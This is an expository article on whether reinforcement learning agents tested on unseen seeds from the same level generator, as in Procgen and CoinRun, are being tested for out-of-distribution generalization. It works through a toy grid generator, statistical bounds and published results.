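# Do held-out levels from the same generator test out-of-distribution generalization?

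## Levels, generators and the standard test on unseen seeds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

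Much of this research takes place in video games and small simulated worlds, and since about 2018 many researchers have used programs to build those worlds. A level is one instance of such a world, such as a maze with its walls, start and goal. A program can generate millions of levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others it has never seen. This has become a standard test of generalization, the ability to do well in situations that were absent from training. The test levels usually come from the same program as the training levels, which makes a good score harder to interpret than it looks.

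### A family of environments

The standard mathematical model of a single world is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. This model fits one maze well, but it has to be extended for a large collection of mazes, where the agent meets many worlds that are similar but not identical.

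*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the extension that the field now uses. It was motivated by website visitors, whose age or device shapes their behavior and does not change during the visit. A contextual Markov decision process consists of a set of contexts and a function that assigns a complete decision process to each context c. These processes share states and actions, but their transition rules, rewards and starting states may differ.

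Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to generated levels. The context is the number or list of parameters that specifies the level, and they put a probability distribution over contexts. The context stays fixed within an episode. Objects inside a level can still move, but the agent gets a different level only when a new episode begins. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, counts wall placement as a context of this kind, along with gravity and the weight of a robot's payload. Biedenkapp contrasts these with variables such as a robot's battery charge, which changes during a task because of what the robot does.

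The agent does not have to see the context itself. In most generated games, it sees a picture of the level but not the number used to generate it, and this does no harm if the picture contains the information the agent needs. Biedenkapp gives a small example where that information is missing: the action and the hidden context are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward only when the two differ. Without the context, the agent cannot tell which action is right.

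Write p for the distribution over levels and R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π on level c. The average return of the policy is then

J_p(π) = E_{c∼p}[R(π, c)],

the return to expect on a level drawn at random from p. The subscript matters, since a policy can have a high J_p and a low J_q, where q is some other distribution over levels.

### How a seed becomes a level

*DiscoGen* (2026) uses "procedural generation" to mean creating levels automatically according to rules instead of designing each one by hand. The program that creates the levels is the generator. Procedurally generated worlds range from flat grids to physics simulations and three-dimensional games.

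A generator makes its random choices with a routine that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream. The generator uses the numbers in order, one for each choice. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game whose generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, each equally likely. The difficulty influences later choices, such as how many sections the level has, how long and tall each one is, and how often obstacles appear. Whatever the seed, the character starts on the far left and the coin lies on the far right.

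Running the generator again with the same seed rebuilds the level exactly, so a researcher can specify a whole training set by listing integers. The integers are only labels, so the levels from seeds 7 and 8 are no more alike than those from seeds 7 and 5,000,000. If every seed is equally likely, the generator's rules determine how often each kind of level appears, and so define the distribution p.

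### Why the field wanted new levels at test time

For years, researchers commonly trained and tested agents in the same environment. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced CoinRun, likened this to testing on the training set in supervised learning, where a separate test set is standard.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger of memorisation with Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions without ever looking at the state of the game. At one time Brute outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. A common remedy was to add noise, for example by making the game occasionally repeat the previous action or by starting the agent in a random place. Such noise defeats Brute, and Zhang and colleagues asked whether it also exposes memorisation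 in neural networks.

They built small mazes in which the agent collects good objects, avoids bad ones and then ends the episode by taking a key, with 2.1 as the highest possible return. A random seed determined each level, and they used separate pools of seeds for training and testing. In the simplest version, a 9 by 9 room with no inner walls, their best agents with convolutional networks (networks suited to images) averaged 2.1 on the training levels whether they trained on 10 levels or 10,000. On new levels, the agents trained on 10 levels averaged −0.1 and those trained on 10,000 averaged 2.1. Adding noise to the training levels barely revealed this difference, because the agents that had memorised their levels still scored well, so testing on new levels was necessary.

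Two years later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar failure across a set of games. The researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in Atari games. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

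### The Procgen protocol

The same paper introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Each game has its own generator, which controls the layout, the graphics, and where and when things appear in the level. In Heist, the generator builds a random maze and scatters coloured locks and matching keys through it, under constraints meant to keep the level solvable. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of the levels in every game were solvable. Each game has an easy and a hard mode. The mode sets only the distribution of levels, so easy mode still contains some fairly hard ones.

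In the easy-mode protocol, researchers train an agent for 25 million time steps on the levels generated from 200 fixed seeds, then measure its average return on levels from the full distribution. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the test levels. Hard mode uses 500 training levels and, by default, 200 million time steps.

Two settings control this in the software. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning toolkit, `start_level` is the lowest seed used and `num_levels` is the number of different levels, with 0 meaning no limit. The full distribution includes the 200 training levels, but the overlap hardly matters. With the 2^32 seeds of the original CoinRun, a random draw would land on one of 200 given seeds about once in 21 million tries.

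Researchers still use the protocol in 2026, with small variations. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested on 100 levels sampled from the rest. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on seeds from 200 onward. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested on 100 levels starting at seed 1000, mostly after 8 million training steps. In all three papers, the same generator made the training and test levels, with the same settings.

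Researchers often report the result as a generalization gap, the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. For training levels c₁, …, cₙ and a test on the full distribution p, this is

Gap(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − J_p(π).

Researchers estimate the second term from a sample of held-out seeds, which are seeds they kept out of training. If a game gives a reward of 1 for a solved level and 0 otherwise, an agent that solves 196 of its 200 training levels and 70 of 100 held-out levels has an estimated gap of 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28.

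A small gap does not by itself mean that an agent performs well, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets of levels and has a gap of about zero. This is one reason Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test return. Keshari wants every paper to also report a random policy's return on both sets.

The formula also assumes that the policy π is fully specified, but a trained network usually outputs probabilities over actions, and the tester can either sample from them or always take the most probable action. These can be very different policies. In Miner, a Procgen digging game, Keshari found that the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on held-out levels when sampling and 0.60 when taking the most probable action, while random play earned 1.17. Keshari also checked twelve published Procgen codebases, eleven of which test on held-out levels.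 All eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents (the kind that learn such probabilities directly), but nine never set this explicitly during evaluation.

### A toy generator

Real generators are too complex to reason about by hand, so a toy game helps. It takes place on a 9 by 9 grid. The agent sees the whole grid and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It must pick up a red key to open the exit, then reach the exit. Doing so earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the agent hasn't reached the exit after 100 moves, the episode ends with a reward of 0. The average return is therefore the fraction of levels that the agent solves.

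Given a seed, the generator starts its stream of random numbers and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a wall probability w, uniformly between 0 and 0.3.
2. Go through the 81 cells in order, drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each, and make the cell a wall if the number is below w.
3. Pick one of the nine cells on the right-hand edge as the exit, and clear any wall there.
4. Put the red key and the agent on two different free cells, chosen at random.
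5. Check that the agent can reach the key and then the exit. If it cannot, keep w and repeat from step 2 with the next numbers in the stream.

Suppose seed 7 gives w = 0.08, seed 8 gives w = 0.27, and the remaining draws produce the two levels below. Here # is a wall, A is the agent, K is the red key and E is the exit.

```
Seed 7 (w = 0.08)        Seed 8 (w = 0.27)

. . . . . . . . .        . # . . # . . # .
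. . # . . . . . .        . . . # . . # . E
. . . . . K . . .        # . # . . # . . .
. . . . . . . # .        . . . . # A . # .
. # . . . . . . .        . # # . . . . . #
. . . . # . . . E        . . . # . # # . .
. . . . . . . . .        # . # . . . . # .
. A . . . . # . .        . . K . # . . . .
. . . # . . . # .        . # . . . # . . #
```

The first level is nearly empty, with 7 walls, and its shortest solution takes 15 moves. The second has 23 walls and a shortest solution of 19 moves, in which the agent first moves away from the exit to fetch the key. An agent that had memorised the moves for seed 7 would fail to solve seed 8.

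Other levels are possible but very rare. Any w above 0 gives every pattern of walls some chance, so the generator can produce a solvable grid with 50 walls, but a researcher who tried a million seeds would almost certainly never see one. Some features are the same for every seed. The grid is always 9 by 9, the key is always red and always opens the exit, and the exit is always on the right-hand edge, much as the coin in CoinRun is always on the far right.

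Suppose an agent trains on 200 seeds of this generator and then solves 98 of 100 levels from new seeds. It has clearly not just memorised 200 sequences of moves. It is harder to tell whether it has learned to find keys and exits, or only something that works on the grids this generator tends to produce.

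## The argument that unseen seeds are not a distribution shift

The toy agent solved 98 of 100 levels that it had never trained on. The argument that this result is not out-of-distribution generalization has four steps.

1. Researchers pick the training seeds and the test seeds in the same way.
2. The same generator, with the same settings, turns both sets of seeds into levels, so both sets of levels are samples from p.
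3. The average return on the test levels is therefore an estimate of J_p(π).
4. A different distribution q has its own average return J_q(π), and an estimate of J_p(π) gives no information about J_q(π) without some assumption that connects q to p.

Even if unseen seeds are not a distribution shift, the test may still be hard, and the agent may still have learned a great deal. Consistent with this argument, *DiscoGen* describes the purpose of generated levels as getting agents to generalise over a distribution instead of fitting the particular levels they saw.

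### Whether both sets of levels come from p

Researchers rarely pick the training seeds at random. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, for example, uses the first 200 integers. This does no harm as long as the random-number routine works equally well for all seeds. If a badly written generator tended to produce emptier grids from low seeds, the argument would fail, but a researcher could discover this by comparing levels from two ranges of seeds.

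Differences in settings are more likely to cause a distribution shift. An agent trained in Procgen's easy mode and tested in hard mode faces one, even though the same program generates all the levels. Some methods also change the settings during training. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, used generators with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. In one of their methods, each win raised the difficulty by 0.01 and each loss lowered it by the same amount, so the distribution of training levels depended on the agent's record. The standard Procgen protocol uses the same fixed settings for training and testing, so the first two steps of the argument hold.

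### How precisely the score estimates J_p

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a tester runs a finished policy once on each of n fresh levels. Write Ĵ for the average return. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

P(|Ĵ − J_p(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% interval of Ĵ ± √(ln 40 / 2n). For 1,000 levels this is about ±0.043, and for 100 levels about ±0.136. The toy agent's 98 out of 100 therefore puts J_p above 0.84. (When each level is simply a success or a failure, an exact binomial calculation does better, and gives roughly 0.93 to 0.998.)

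Here n counts different levels, so extra episodes on the same levels don't increase it. Keshari ran 384 episodes per trained network on the held-out set, all on the same 100 levels. The repeats average out the randomness in the agent's actions, but not the randomness in which 100 levels are in the set. Keshari also found that the seed controlling which levels the evaluation drew was one of two choices that could change a conclusion of the paper.

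The inequality also requires that the policy be fixed before anyone draws the levels. This rules out the 200 training levels, because the policy was trained to do well on them. Theory can partly get around this problem. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) adapts a type of guarantee from supervised learning, using a set of example environments to derive upper limits on a robot controller's expected cost in new ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the general form of these guarantees: with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the error on the sample is within ε of the error on the distribution that supplied it. More levels make ε smaller, but the guarantee still applies only to that distribution, p.

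### What the score implies about a different distribution

A natural measure of how far q is from p is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set B of levels:

TV(p, q) = max_B |p(B) − q(B)|.

For returns between 0 and 1, it limits how much the average return can change:

|J_p(π) − J_q(π)| ≤ TV(p, q).

This follows from writing the difference as a sum over levels, J_p − J_q = Σ_c (p(c) − q(c)) R(π, c). The sum is largest when the policy earns 1 on every level that is more likely under p than under q, and 0 on all the others, and it then equals the total variation distance.

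Now suppose q is the toy generator with blue keys in place of red ones. Every level from p has a red key and no level from q does, so the distance is 1, and the inequality allows any difference between an agent's two scores, which lie between 0 and 1. An agent that fetches any key might score 0.98 on both distributions, while one that fetches only red things might score 0.98 on p and 0 on q. No number of new seeds from p would distinguish these two agents, because they score the same on p.

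If p and q overlap, the score becomes informative. Suppose the new generator draws the wall probability w between 0 and 0.15, where the old one drew it between 0 and 0.3. No level is then more than twice as likely under q as it was under p, so the failure rate can at most double, and an agent that fails on 2% of levels from p fails on at most 4% of levels from q. In general, if q(c) ≤ M·p(c) for every level c, then

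1 − J_q(π) ≤ M·(1 − J_p(π)).

This is one assumption that connects q to p. It works well when M is small and fails completely when q includes levels that p never produces.

A bound that rules nothing out does not imply that the policy will fail. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* describes a similar bound for classifiers, in which the error on new data is at most the sum of the error on the old data, a distance between the two distributions (twice the one above), and a term for how much the correct answers differ. The survey lists two weaknesses: nobody can estimate the distance from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions, and the distance does not depend on which classifiers are under consideration. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it allows the errors to fall on any set of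 inputs. Real policies seldom concentrate their failures on exactly the levels that q favours.

So an agent may well do fine with blue keys, but to be confident of that we need evidence other than the score, such as knowing that its network receives black-and-white images. Kirk and colleagues make this point about the whole field, noting that it is easy to invent families of levels where generalising to new levels is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. Every result of this kind therefore depends on further assumptions, stated or not.

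### Protocols A, B and C

Kirk and colleagues also consider environments in which researchers control only the seed. They argue that the only meaningful choice is how many seeds to train on, and that the only meaningful test set is the full distribution, since any other set of seeds is just a sample from it. They distinguish three protocols.

In protocol A, the agent trains on a single level and is tested on the full distribution. Kirk and colleagues found no example of this in purely seed-based environments, probably because this protocol is so hard. In protocol B, the agent trains on a small fixed set of levels, so few that it could do well on them and badly elsewhere, and is again tested on the full distribution. Both modes of Procgen work this way. In protocol C, the agent trains on the full distribution except for a few held-out seeds, which are used for the test. This is common in environments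 whose designers were not mainly concerned with generalization, such as MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and the NetHack Learning Environment, built on a dungeon game.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that C rewards better optimisation but tests generalization only in a weak sense, by ruling out memorisation. In the toy game, an agent that has trained on ten million seeds has in effect trained on p, so the held-out levels differ from its past training levels no more than its next batch of training levels would. Kirk and colleagues still want C to become the default in all of reinforcement learning, because researchers used to test agents in the same environment they had trained them in.

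All three protocols estimate J_p, but they differ in how much of p the agent has seen beforehand. The most serious objection to the argument is based on this difference.

### Two hundred levels are not the whole distribution

Under protocol B, the agent trains on p̂, the distribution that gives each of 200 levels a probability of 1/200, rather than on p itself. The total variation distance between p̂ and p is almost exactly 1, because those 200 levels have all of the probability under p̂ and almost none under p. By the measure used above, an agent that moves from its training levels to new seeds faces about the largest shift possible. Kirk and colleagues' own formal description of Procgen also gives training and testing different distributions over seeds.

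This is right about the agent's situation, but it applies equally to every learner that trains on a finite sample. An image classifier is also trained on p̂ and tested on p. The resulting drop in performance is the generalization gap, and machine learning researchers usually reserve "distribution shift" for test data from a different source. Adding training seeds makes p̂ more representative of p, and in the simplest mazes of Zhang and colleagues the gap disappeared with 10,000 training levels. But if keys are red in every training level and blue in the test levels, adding more red-key levels does not make p̂ more representative of the test levels.

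The change from p̂ to p can still hurt performance more in reinforcement learning than the comparison with image classifiers suggests. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, while accepting that training and test levels come from the same distribution. They imagine a robot zookeeper looking for the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have been better. The map shows where the otters are, but a robot with limited training cannot reliably read it, so their location is in effect hidden.

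Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a guessing game built from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The agent names the item in a picture, loses a point for each wrong answer, and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is the perfect strategy on training pictures whose labels it has learned. When it misclassified a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. A variant that moved on to its next most likely label after a wrong guess did just as well in training and much better in the test. As a hypothetical example, if the network is right about 90% of new pictures and an episode allows 20 guesses, the DQN agent averages −2 points per episode, while an agent whose second guess is always right averages −0.1.

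Ghosh and colleagues start with the set of decision processes consistent with everything the agent saw in training, each weighted by its plausibility. At the start of each episode, one of these processes is drawn at random, and the agent has to act without knowing which. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one in which the agent cannot see the full state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part is due to the agent's ignorance. If the initial weights are right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

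The best policy for new levels therefore generally needs a memory, because earlier events in an episode help identify which process the agent is in. The best policy without a memory is generally partly random, which may be part of the reason Keshari's Miner agents did so much better when they sampled their actions. A policy that is optimal for one of the plausible processes can do arbitrarily badly in the test, and so can one that adds the same kind of randomness everywhere.

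Ghosh and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. They compared it with PPO, a widely used learning method, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. LEEP had clearly higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. When they cut Maze to 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four games is a small sample, but the result shows that a test on unseen seeds can be hard even though the levels come from p and the test still measures J_p.

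### Outside the convex hull of the training data

Another objection comes from geometry. Writers often equate in-distribution testing with interpolation, or filling in between known cases, and out-of-distribution testing with extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the usual geometric definition, in which a new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For points on a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

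In high dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. For N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the probability that the next point lands in their hull tends to 0 as d grows, unless N is larger than about 2^(d/2)/d, which is around 10^13 points at d = 100. Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They took random subsets of the features that a trained network computes from ImageNet photographs and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when training and test data come from one distribution.

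The toy game is an extreme case, because every new wall pattern lies outside the hull of the training patterns, however many there are. If we write 1 for a wall and 0 for a free cell, each grid is a corner of an 81-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. By this definition, testing on any seed that gives a new wall pattern is extrapolation.

Falling outside the convex hull of the training levels does not make held-out levels out-of-distribution. If it did, the ordinary test set of nearly every image classifier would be out-of-distribution too, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. The four steps of the argument concern how researchers obtain the levels, not the levels' geometry. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to generalization.

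Their result does count against the common claim that held-out seeds "only test interpolation", which has no definite meaning until the space is specified. The toy game's test levels are never inside the hull in the space of all 81 cells, but they almost always are when measured by the single number w, because a new w has a 2 in 201 chance, or about 1%, of falling outside the range of 200 earlier draws.

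Researchers disagree about which space is right for neural networks. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied small image classifiers whose last hidden layer outputs 128 numbers. Compressing these to between 4 and 8 numbers preserved the accuracy, and in the compressed space the great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. Closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) takes an intermediate position, that all test images fall outside the hull but only to a limited extent. A test level can therefore be outside the hull and still very close to the training levels.

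### A very large number of levels

Generators can also make so many levels that each new one seems certain to be truly novel. Justesen and colleagues estimate that each of their four games has about 10^8 possible levels at low difficulty and 10^24 at high difficulty. The toy generator is at the upper end of this range, with 2^81 (about 2.4 × 10^24) wall patterns before it discards unsolvable grids.

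Numbers like these rule out a lookup table, but they do not make p any broader. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so a well-shuffled pack is almost certainly in an order that no pack has been in before, but it is still the same kind of pack. Justesen and colleagues themselves warned that training on generated levels can lead to overfitting "on a higher level", to the generator's distribution. In Frogs, a game about crossing a busy road, their best agents won 57% of generated levels at the highest difficulty but never won any of the five levels that people had designed.

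### Probability, support and geometry

The objections concern how probable a level is, whether the generator can produce it at all, and where it lies relative to the training levels. A hypothetical hand-drawn level for the toy game helps to distinguish these three properties.

```
. . . . . . . . E
# # # # # # # # .
. . . . . . . # .
. # # # # # . # .
. # K . . # . # .
. # . . . # . # .
. # . . . . . # .
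. # # # # # # # .
A . . . . . . . .
```

The agent has to follow the corridor to the middle, take the key and walk back out, which takes at least 60 moves. The levels from seeds 7 and 8 took 15 and 19 moves.

For a given w, the chance of drawing exactly these 30 walls and 51 free cells is w^30 · (1 − w)^51. Within the generator's range, this peaks at about 2.6 × 10^−24, when w = 0.3. Averaging over w makes it roughly ten times smaller, which more than offsets the increase from later clearing the exit and discarding unsolvable grids. So the spiral's probability is at most about 3 × 10^−24.

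The generator regularly produces crowded grids, but each particular one is extremely improbable, so low probability is not what makes the spiral unusual. The same calculation for the layout from seed 8, an ordinary level with 23 walls, gives a probability of at most about 10^−21. Any other arrangement of 30 walls is exactly as likely as the spiral when the generator draws the walls.

High probability doesn't show that a level is ordinary either. At w = 0.27, the most probable wall pattern is an empty room, which is about nine billion times as probable as the pattern from seed 8. But the generator would produce an empty room only about once in a hundred billion levels, because it nearly always places around 22 walls. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give a similar example with images. If a bell-shaped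 distribution has a plain grey image at its centre, that image has the highest probability density, but random samples never look like it. The samples come from the typical set, which is the set of outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average.

The formal notion of typicality does not mark the spiral as unusual either. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that typical sets are hard to define except in simple cases, such as distributions with independent components. The toy game's walls are independent once w is fixed, and the probability of a wall pattern then depends only on the number of walls. The spiral's 30 walls are unremarkable at w = 0.3, where the average is about 24.

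Mazes with long corridors are atypical as a class. There are about 1.4 × 10^22 ways to place 30 walls on 81 cells. Even if a trillion of them formed long winding corridors, such mazes would together turn up about three times in a trillion levels at w = 0.3. An agent could fail on every one of them with no measurable effect on J_p. A test of only these mazes has a different distribution from p, although the generator could in principle produce each of them. The inequality with M still applies, but for a test on this one spiral, M is more than 10^23, which is too large for the inequality to give a useful guarantee.

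Being in-distribution is thus a fact about how someone obtained a set of test levels, and it makes little sense to ask it of a single level. Being in the support is a fact about a level and a generator. It is a weak one, and in practice partly a matter of luck, since a generator with 2^32 seeds can reach only about 4.3 billion of the levels that its rules allow. Interpolation is a fact about position in some named space. The toy game provides most of the combinations:

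| Test levels | Same distribution as training? | Possible under the generator's rules? | w inside the trained range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| w drawn between 0 and 0.15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| w drawn between 0.4 and 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Hand-drawn spirals with 30 walls | No | Yes | No w to compare |
| Blue keys in place of red | No | No | Yes |

The row for w between 0.4 and 0.5 is perhaps the most surprising. Those settings are well outside anything used in training, but every solvable grid they produce could also have come from the original rules.

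## What a score on unseen seeds does measure

A test on new seeds stays within the training distribution p, but it can still distinguish an agent that has memorised its training levels from one that has learned what those levels have in common, for example that saws are deadly and gaps must be jumped. The two agents can get similar scores on the training levels.

In their CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues compared a small three-layer network, Nature-CNN, with a deeper one, IMPALA-CNN. After training on 500 levels, the two performed almost equally well on those levels, solving 97.9% and 99.2% of them, but on unseen levels they solved 70.5% and 80.3%.

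*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) found a similar pattern across the 16 Procgen games. The standard IMPALA network keeps a separate value for each region of the picture. Impoola averages these values over the whole picture, which makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears. In easy mode, this helped only slightly on the training levels but clearly more on unseen ones. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the standard design, with 35% fewer parameters. Most of this improvement would not have been visible from training scores alone.

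### How many levels it takes

Cobbe and colleagues also measured how the gap in CoinRun depends on the number of training levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They repeated everything five times and tested each agent for 10,000 episodes. Some of the results, as percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen |
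|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Both networks start with a gap of about 33 points. With 4,000 training levels, the gap is about 2 points for IMPALA-CNN but still 12 for Nature-CNN. Nature-CNN, the smaller network, narrows its gap partly by getting worse at its training levels, because it can no longer memorise them all.

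The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones. The gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels had an average score of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 levels, the averages were 11.7 and 11.4, and with an unlimited supply, both were about 16.

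In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score first fell and then rose as Cobbe and colleagues added training levels, whereas in supervised learning it usually only falls as the training set grows. They attribute the rise to a natural curriculum, in which a larger set contains more levels of every difficulty and skills learned on the easy ones help with the hard ones.

The Procgen paper reported similar results a year later. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game for 200 million steps. In almost all the games, the agents strongly overfitted small training sets, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. They chose 500 levels for the standard hard-mode test because agents begin to generalize at around that number. The protocol therefore mostly measures how much an agent can learn from a small sample of levels.

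### Why an unlimited supply closes the gap

The near-zero gaps in the last row of the table follow from the way the researchers trained those agents. Suppose that an agent gets a fresh level in every training episode. Let π_t be its policy just before episode t, and c_t the level it is about to play. The policy depends on earlier levels but not on this one, so

E[R(π_t, c_t) | π_t] = J_p(π_t).

The training return then estimates the same quantity as the test return, so the expected gap is zero however good or bad the policy is. With 200 fixed levels, the agent has usually played c_t many times, so its policy depends on c_t and the equation no longer holds.

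The CoinRun agents trained on unlimited levels all have train-test gaps of less than one point, but their test returns show that one network fails on 10% of unseen levels and the other on less than 2%. Cobbe and colleagues considered the training curve on unlimited levels a reasonable substitute for a generalization test. They still preferred a fixed training set, because a change that only speeds up learning would also improve the curve.

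### Comparing a score with random play

The agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved two thirds of the unseen ones, but an agent trained with its view blanked out solves about half the levels in Procgen's slightly different version of the game. It scores about 5 points out of 10, and each level gives either all 10 points or none. It presumably solves that many because the coin is always to the right.

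Keshari used experiments published in September 2026 to argue that every paper should report a random policy's return. Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games in easy mode, using 200 levels and 8 million steps, about a third of the standard budget. Each game had six agents, one for each combination of two network designs and three random seeds. Keshari tested them on 100 held-out levels, both by sampling actions and by always taking the most probable one. A policy that chose uniformly at random among the 15 available actions played the same levels.

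The table gives average returns on the held-out levels. The gap is for sampled actions. The last column is based on a statistical test that corrects for comparing eight games at once.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable actions | Gap | Sampled score above chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | Yes |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | Yes |
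| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | Yes |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | Yes |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | Unclear |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | Unclear |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | No |

In BigFish and BossFight, all six agents beat random play, but the two network designs differed so much that the averages did not pass the test. In Heist, the agents showed no sign of an advantage. A solved level earns a reward of 10 and an unsolved one earns nothing, so the average scores imply that the agents solved about 29% of new levels and random play about 32%.

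More training did not improve agents' scores on held-out levels in Heist. Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps, with 256 copies of the game running in parallel instead of 16. These agents solved about 69% of the training levels but still only 30% of the held-out levels. Without the random policy's score for comparison, readers might have mistaken 30% for modest generalization.

However, random play is easy to beat. The Dodgeball agents clearly beat it with a score of 1.09, but Cobbe and colleagues report that a trained blind agent scores 1.5 in that game. Keshari acknowledges this weakness and also acknowledges that the agents trained for 8 million steps were weaker than those in most Procgen papers. The training code omitted a standard rescaling of the rewards, which probably contributed. The study is therefore better evidence about how to interpret a score than about how well Procgen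 agents can play.

### Sampled and most probable actions

In Miner, all six agents beat random play when they sampled their actions and fell below it when they took the most probable ones. But all six FruitBot agents did better with their most probable actions, so no fixed correction can convert scores from sampled actions into scores from most probable actions, or the reverse.

Keshari considers two explanations for the poor results in Miner. One is that an agent without randomness can get stuck. If its preferred action leaves the picture unchanged, it will repeat that action at every step, whereas random play would eventually do something else. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) write in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that a team in a 2020 Procgen competition reported this problem. The team scored better in every game by keeping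 some randomness but choosing the likelier actions more often.

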